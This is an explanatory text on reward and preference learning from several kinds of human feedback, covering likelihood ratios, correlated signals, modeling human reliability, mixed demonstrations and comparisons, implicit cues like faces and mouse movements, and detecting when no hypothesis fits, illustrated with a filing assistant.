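Suppose the learner assumes that 90% of displeased users complain, when in fact 10% do and contented users never do. If 300 of 1,000 users are displeased, 30 complain, and the learner estimates that about 33 are displeased. Now suppose the records also show who later moved the document. Half of the displeased users do this, whether or not they complained, and contented users never do. Of the 150 people who move the document, 15 had complained. The learner's assumption predicts about 135, so the assumption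 must be wrong.

The same counts give a better estimate. Only 10% of the people who moved the document had complained. If they are typical of displeased users, the 30 complaints came from 10% of a group of 300:

displeased users = complaints × moves / people who did both = 30 × 150 / 15 = 300

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

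The estimate is too low if the people who complain also tend to be the ones who move the document. Suppose again that 200 of the displeased users are mildly annoyed and 4% of them complain, while 100 are badly upset and 22% of them complain. If 35% of the annoyed users and 80% of the upset ones move the document, the totals are still 30 complaints and 150 moves, but about 20 people do both. The formula then gives about 220 displeased users, which is still below the true 300 but much closer than the earlier estimate of 33.

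If contented users sometimes complain or move documents too, two signals aren't enough, because the learner has five unknowns (the share of displeased users, and two rates for each group) but only three observed rates. With a third signal, there are seven unknowns and seven observed rates. If the three signals are independent within each group and all carry some information, the observed rates determine everything except which group is the displeased one, which the designer still has to specify.

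### When likelihoods multiply

The general rule for two reactions is:

P(both reactions | preference) = P(first | preference) × P(second | first reaction and preference)

If the reactions are independent once the preference is known, the last term simplifies to P(second | preference), and the two likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a thumbs-up and a "thanks" each have a ratio of 4. Starting from 25%, either one alone raises the assistant's confidence in "Legal" to 57%. If they are independent, both together have a ratio of 16 and raise it to 84%. But if the user's software sends "thanks" automatically whenever she clicks the thumbs-up, the combined ratio is still 4, and the confidence should stay at 57%.

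Real signals often fall between these extremes. In the table, each signal is positive after 80% of correct filings and 20% of incorrect ones, and the second signal sometimes repeats the first.

| How often the second signal repeats the first | Combined ratio of two positive signals | Belief, from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 | 84% |
| A quarter of the time | 8.5 | 74% |
| Half of the time | 6 | 67% |
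| Always | 4 | 57% |

Even a moderate amount of repetition removes most of the second signal's value, and the repetition is hard to detect. Two independent signals that are each right 80% of the time agree in 68% of cases. If the second signal repeats the first in half of the cases, they agree in 84%. Two independent signals that are each right 91% of the time would also agree in 84% of cases. A learner that judges accuracy by agreement will therefore overestimate the accuracy of signals that repeat each other.

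*MAVRL* (2026) builds on the multiplication rule by giving each type of feedback its own likelihood. The likelihoods determine how much weight each type gets, so the designer doesn't have to set the weights by hand, but the weights can be wrong if the likelihoods are. *MAVRL* reports better reward recovery from learning the types jointly.

### How reliable a person is in each kind of feedback

Suppose the user drags three contracts into "Legal" in a hurry, then answers "Sales" when the assistant asks where they belong. In the choice formula, if the folder she prefers is worth one unit more than the other, each choice shifts the log-odds by β. Let β be 0.4 for hurried drags, which are right 60% of the time, and 2.2 for answers, which are right 90% of the time. The drags add 1.2 in favour of "Legal" and the answer adds 2.2 in favour of "Sales", so the assistant should be 73% confident in "Sales".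 If the assistant assumes β = 1 for both kinds of feedback, the drags add 3 and the answer only 1, and it becomes 88% confident in "Legal".

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how such errors affect reward learning. Their simulated people gave feedback in a grid of coloured tiles by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or choosing where to stop the robot. The learner first collected 20 pieces of calibration feedback on four tasks with known rewards and fitted β to them. It then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. The researchers compared this learner with one that assumed β = 1 and one that was given the true value.

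When people made many mistakes, the fitted learner did much better than the default and about as well as the one that knew β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person makes a choice that falls short of her best option, then:

P(her choice | her true preferences) ≤ exp(−β × shortfall)

For a shortfall of one unit, this limit is 37% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. A learner that overrates her reliability therefore nearly rules out her true preferences after one mistake.

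Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing a teacher's accuracy too low rather than too high, whereas Griffith and colleagues recommend the closest overestimate. Their tests differed, since Griffith and colleagues' learner could also rely on the game's score. Ghosal and colleagues mostly measured how well a robot behaved when it followed the average inferred reward, and a weak estimate of the reward can still lead to the right behavior. Underestimating β also did harm when they measured how far the inferred reward values were from the true ones. A low guess is also less safe when a learner combines signals, because giving too little weight to one signal gives too much to the others, as the default did with the user's answer.

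Reliability also affects which kind of feedback a learner should request. If a person makes many mistakes, a comparison can be more informative than a demonstration, even though a demonstration lets her choose among many routes. She will often demonstrate a route that reveals little about her preferences, while a comparison can limit her to two revealing options. At low values of β, comparisons were more informative even when the person was equally reliable at both. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. Using the correct β values in that test mattered most when the learner chose which feedback to request.

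Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. One simulated person was short-sighted and paid too much attention to extreme moments. The loss was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases, where 0 means behaving as well as with the true reward and 1 means no better than random. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two results are hard to tell apart. Fitting β did not help when people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

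The researchers then tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by keeping the piece sliding at six steps a second, but they set no time limit for comparisons. For each reward, the learner fitted β on the other four. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference with comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose between the two types (p = 0.0001). With so few people, these p-values give little evidence of how much reliability varies in a larger group.

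The method needs tasks where the learner already knows what the person wants. An office could ask its users to follow a made-up filing scheme for ten minutes and record their corrections, but they might be more careful during the exercise than in their normal work.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and other mixtures

Two kinds of feedback are most useful together when each supplies what the other lacks. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* combines demonstrations with comparisons for this reason. A demonstration covers a whole task but is often clumsy, especially if the person has to steer a robot arm with many joints. It can also misrepresent what the person wants. The paper cites a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues which suggests that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A comparison can reveal this preference, but each choice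 between two options provides at most one bit of information, so identifying one of 16 equally likely possibilities takes at least four answers.

The method, called DemPref, uses the demonstrations to form a first belief about the reward and then refines it with questions:

belief ∝ prior × P(each demonstration | reward) × P(each answer | reward)

Multiplying the terms assumes that the person doesn't consider her earlier demonstrations when she gives a new one, and that each answer depends only on the question and her preferences.

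The researchers prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The robot doesn't choose the demonstrations, so they are equally informative whenever they arrive, but its questions are more useful once it has a rough idea of the answer. The proof depends on the feedback model being correct. If the robot wrongly takes bold driving as a sign that the person wants a bold car, it may ask about the wrong possibilities.

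*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) reported that an early version of DemPref was significantly more efficient in numerical experiments than questions alone. The later work added simulations and two user studies with a robot arm, in which DemPref learned more efficiently than the alternatives and people preferred it.

Adding more kinds of feedback doesn't always help. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated six kinds in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025): ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for groups of similar situations) and comparisons between descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on 10,000 examples of each kind and tested the models in ten environments, mostly walking or swimming robots and driving tasks.

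The two descriptive kinds of feedback generally worked best, except in the swimming task, where demonstrations did. The descriptive kinds also worked well with noise, although they would be difficult to collect from real people. The researchers then averaged the predictions of all six models. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average did as well as the best single kind, but in Walker2d, a two-legged one, it did no better than the typical single kind. Giving less weight to models that were less certain didn't reliably fix this shortfall, possibly because their certainty was badly calibrated.

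In preliminary tests with an earlier version of HalfCheetah, corrections were the weakest kind of feedback, and every pair without them did better than either of its kinds alone. Leaving corrections out of groups of three also improved the results significantly. A plain average gives poor and good models equal weight, whereas a product of correct likelihoods would give a poor model less.

Metz and colleagues also found that a learned reward could correlate closely with the true reward and still produce poor behaviour, as it did with a four-legged robot. In a humanoid, a weakly correlated reward produced near-expert behaviour. So a designer can't choose which signals to keep just by checking how well they agree with a trusted score. Because all the feedback was simulated and the added errors were random, the experiment doesn't show whether one kind of feedback can correct a systematic misunderstanding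 in another.

### Faces, mouse movements and follow-up messages

People give many useful signals unintentionally. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), participants watched an agent do a set task imperfectly while researchers recorded the participants' faces. Because the researchers knew the task, they could train a neural network to predict from a participant's face how well the agent was doing, including the reward it earned and the advantage of its action.

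The network could use recorded reactions to rank events in the task, and live reactions improved the agent's behaviour. The network could also evaluate a robot arm's movements in a new task. For the filing assistant, facial expressions could help distinguish a user who looked and was content from one who looked and was annoyed, or who never looked. But Cui and colleagues' participants were there to watch the agent, while an office user's frown may be a reaction to something else, such as an email.

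Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected similar signals from people using chatbots. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid online workers over 1,336 questions and used webcams to estimate where the workers looked. Adding these signals to a model that predicted preferences from the text of the replies raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%. When the researchers used the predictions to train eight language models, the relative improvement in answer quality nearly tripled.

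If the predictions are choices between two equally likely options, 64% accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, compared with 1.2 for the text alone. About four independent predictions at 1.8 would equal one thumbs-up with a 10% error rate. Mouse movements accompany nearly every reply, while Google's developers rated only 0.6% of messages, so the movements could provide more evidence in total. But predictions from one person's movements aren't independent, because they all reflect her habits. If she always reads slowly, her movements would give the same misleading evidence each time. She may also not want a webcam recording her as she reads.

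In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied users' follow-up messages in two large collections of chatbot conversations. They tested whether a model improves when it learns from the content of a follow-up, such as a request for clarification, and not only from whether it was positive or negative. Learning from the content as well helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written for testing, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. They describe such feedback as a noisy learning signal.

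A clearly worded follow-up can still be ambiguous. If a user asks for a summary of a contract and then writes "make it shorter", the summary may have been too long, or she may have since decided to put it on a slide. If such a request follows 60% of poor summaries and 40% of good ones, it multiplies the odds that the summary was poor by only 1.5, but a learner that treats every request for changes as a complaint would penalise the summary heavily.

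### Noticing that no explanation fits

A learner can test its own assumptions by estimating β instead of fixing it in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot estimates both what the person wants and β, which reflects how well that explains her input. The estimated β is high if some preference explains her input well, but if none does, it falls towards zero, where the input no longer changes the robot's belief about what she wants.

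Suppose the filing assistant considers only two schemes, sorting contracts by type (in "Legal") or by client (in "Clients"), but the user sorts them by age and moves old ones to "Archive". With β = 3, the assistant expects someone who sorts by type to choose "Archive" 4.3% of the time and someone who sorts by client to choose it 1% of the time. With β = 0, it expects her to choose each of the four available folders 25% of the time. The table starts with even odds on the two schemes and on the two values of β.

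| Contracts moved to "Archive" | Belief in "by type" if β is fixed at 3 | Belief in "by type" if the assistant also estimates β | Probability that β is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 53% | 90% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 99.7% |

With β fixed, the assistant becomes almost certain of whichever of two wrong explanations fits the person's feedback better. When it also estimates β, it stays undecided between them and detects that neither explains the feedback well.

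Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that moves cups and whose possible goals involve only efficiency, closeness to the table, and distance from a laptop. Given a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred that goal with the highest β. A real person's less exact demonstration led to the same goal with a somewhat lower β. Given a demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which wasn't among its possible goals, the robot spread probability almost evenly over all the goals it had, at the lowest values of β.

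The robot could then ask for clarification, give the input less weight, or ignore it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that ignoring an unexplained correction may be appropriate for a robot working close to a person. Ignoring an override would be risky, though. A correction that fits none of the robot's explanations may be the best evidence that the explanations are wrong, so asking seems better. A low β also doesn't show why the input fits badly. The user may want something the assistant hasn't considered, or she may be careless.

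The method misses mistakes that fit the data. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can sometimes explain a person's input fairly well even when what she really wants is not among the preferences it considers. It then treats the difference as noise. This becomes more likely as the robot considers more possible preferences. If all the old contracts come from one client, sorting by age looks the same as sorting by client, and β stays high. More varied input could reveal the error, since an old contract from another client would also go to "Archive".

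A consistent misreading of silence is harder to catch. A check for poor fit would have found almost nothing wrong with the assistant that took silence for approval and stuck to "Legal". Later moves could have exposed the mistake, as they did for the learner that misjudged how many people complain.

### What the signals have in common

Each new signal needs its own feedback model. A yes-or-no signal adds at least two unknown rates, one for right actions and one for wrong ones. If five such signals are independent, the learner needs five numbers for right actions and five for wrong ones. Allowing for every possible dependence among the signals raises this to 31 for each, which makes it tempting to assume independence even where it is false.

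Combining several kinds of feedback fails badly when all the signals depend on the same limited view. Suppose a new rule puts supplier contracts under "Purchasing", and the user would recognise a wrong filing only 20% of the time. Each signal, such as a thumbs-up, a friendly message or a smile, is positive 90% of the time if the filing seems right to her and 10% if it seems wrong.

| Positive signals from the user | Combined ratio if the learner assumes independence | Correct combined ratio |
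|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 1.25 |

She reacts to 80% of wrong filings just as she would to right ones, so the correct ratio can't exceed 1.25 (1/0.8), even if the learner adds a camera or reads her messages. False beliefs can also affect several kinds of feedback at once, as they did in Shaheen and colleagues' experiment.

A better second signal for this assistant would come from someone who sees different evidence, such as a colleague in purchasing who searches for the contract and can't find it. If a failed search follows 30% of wrong filings and 2% of right ones, one failed search divides the odds that the filing was right by 15.
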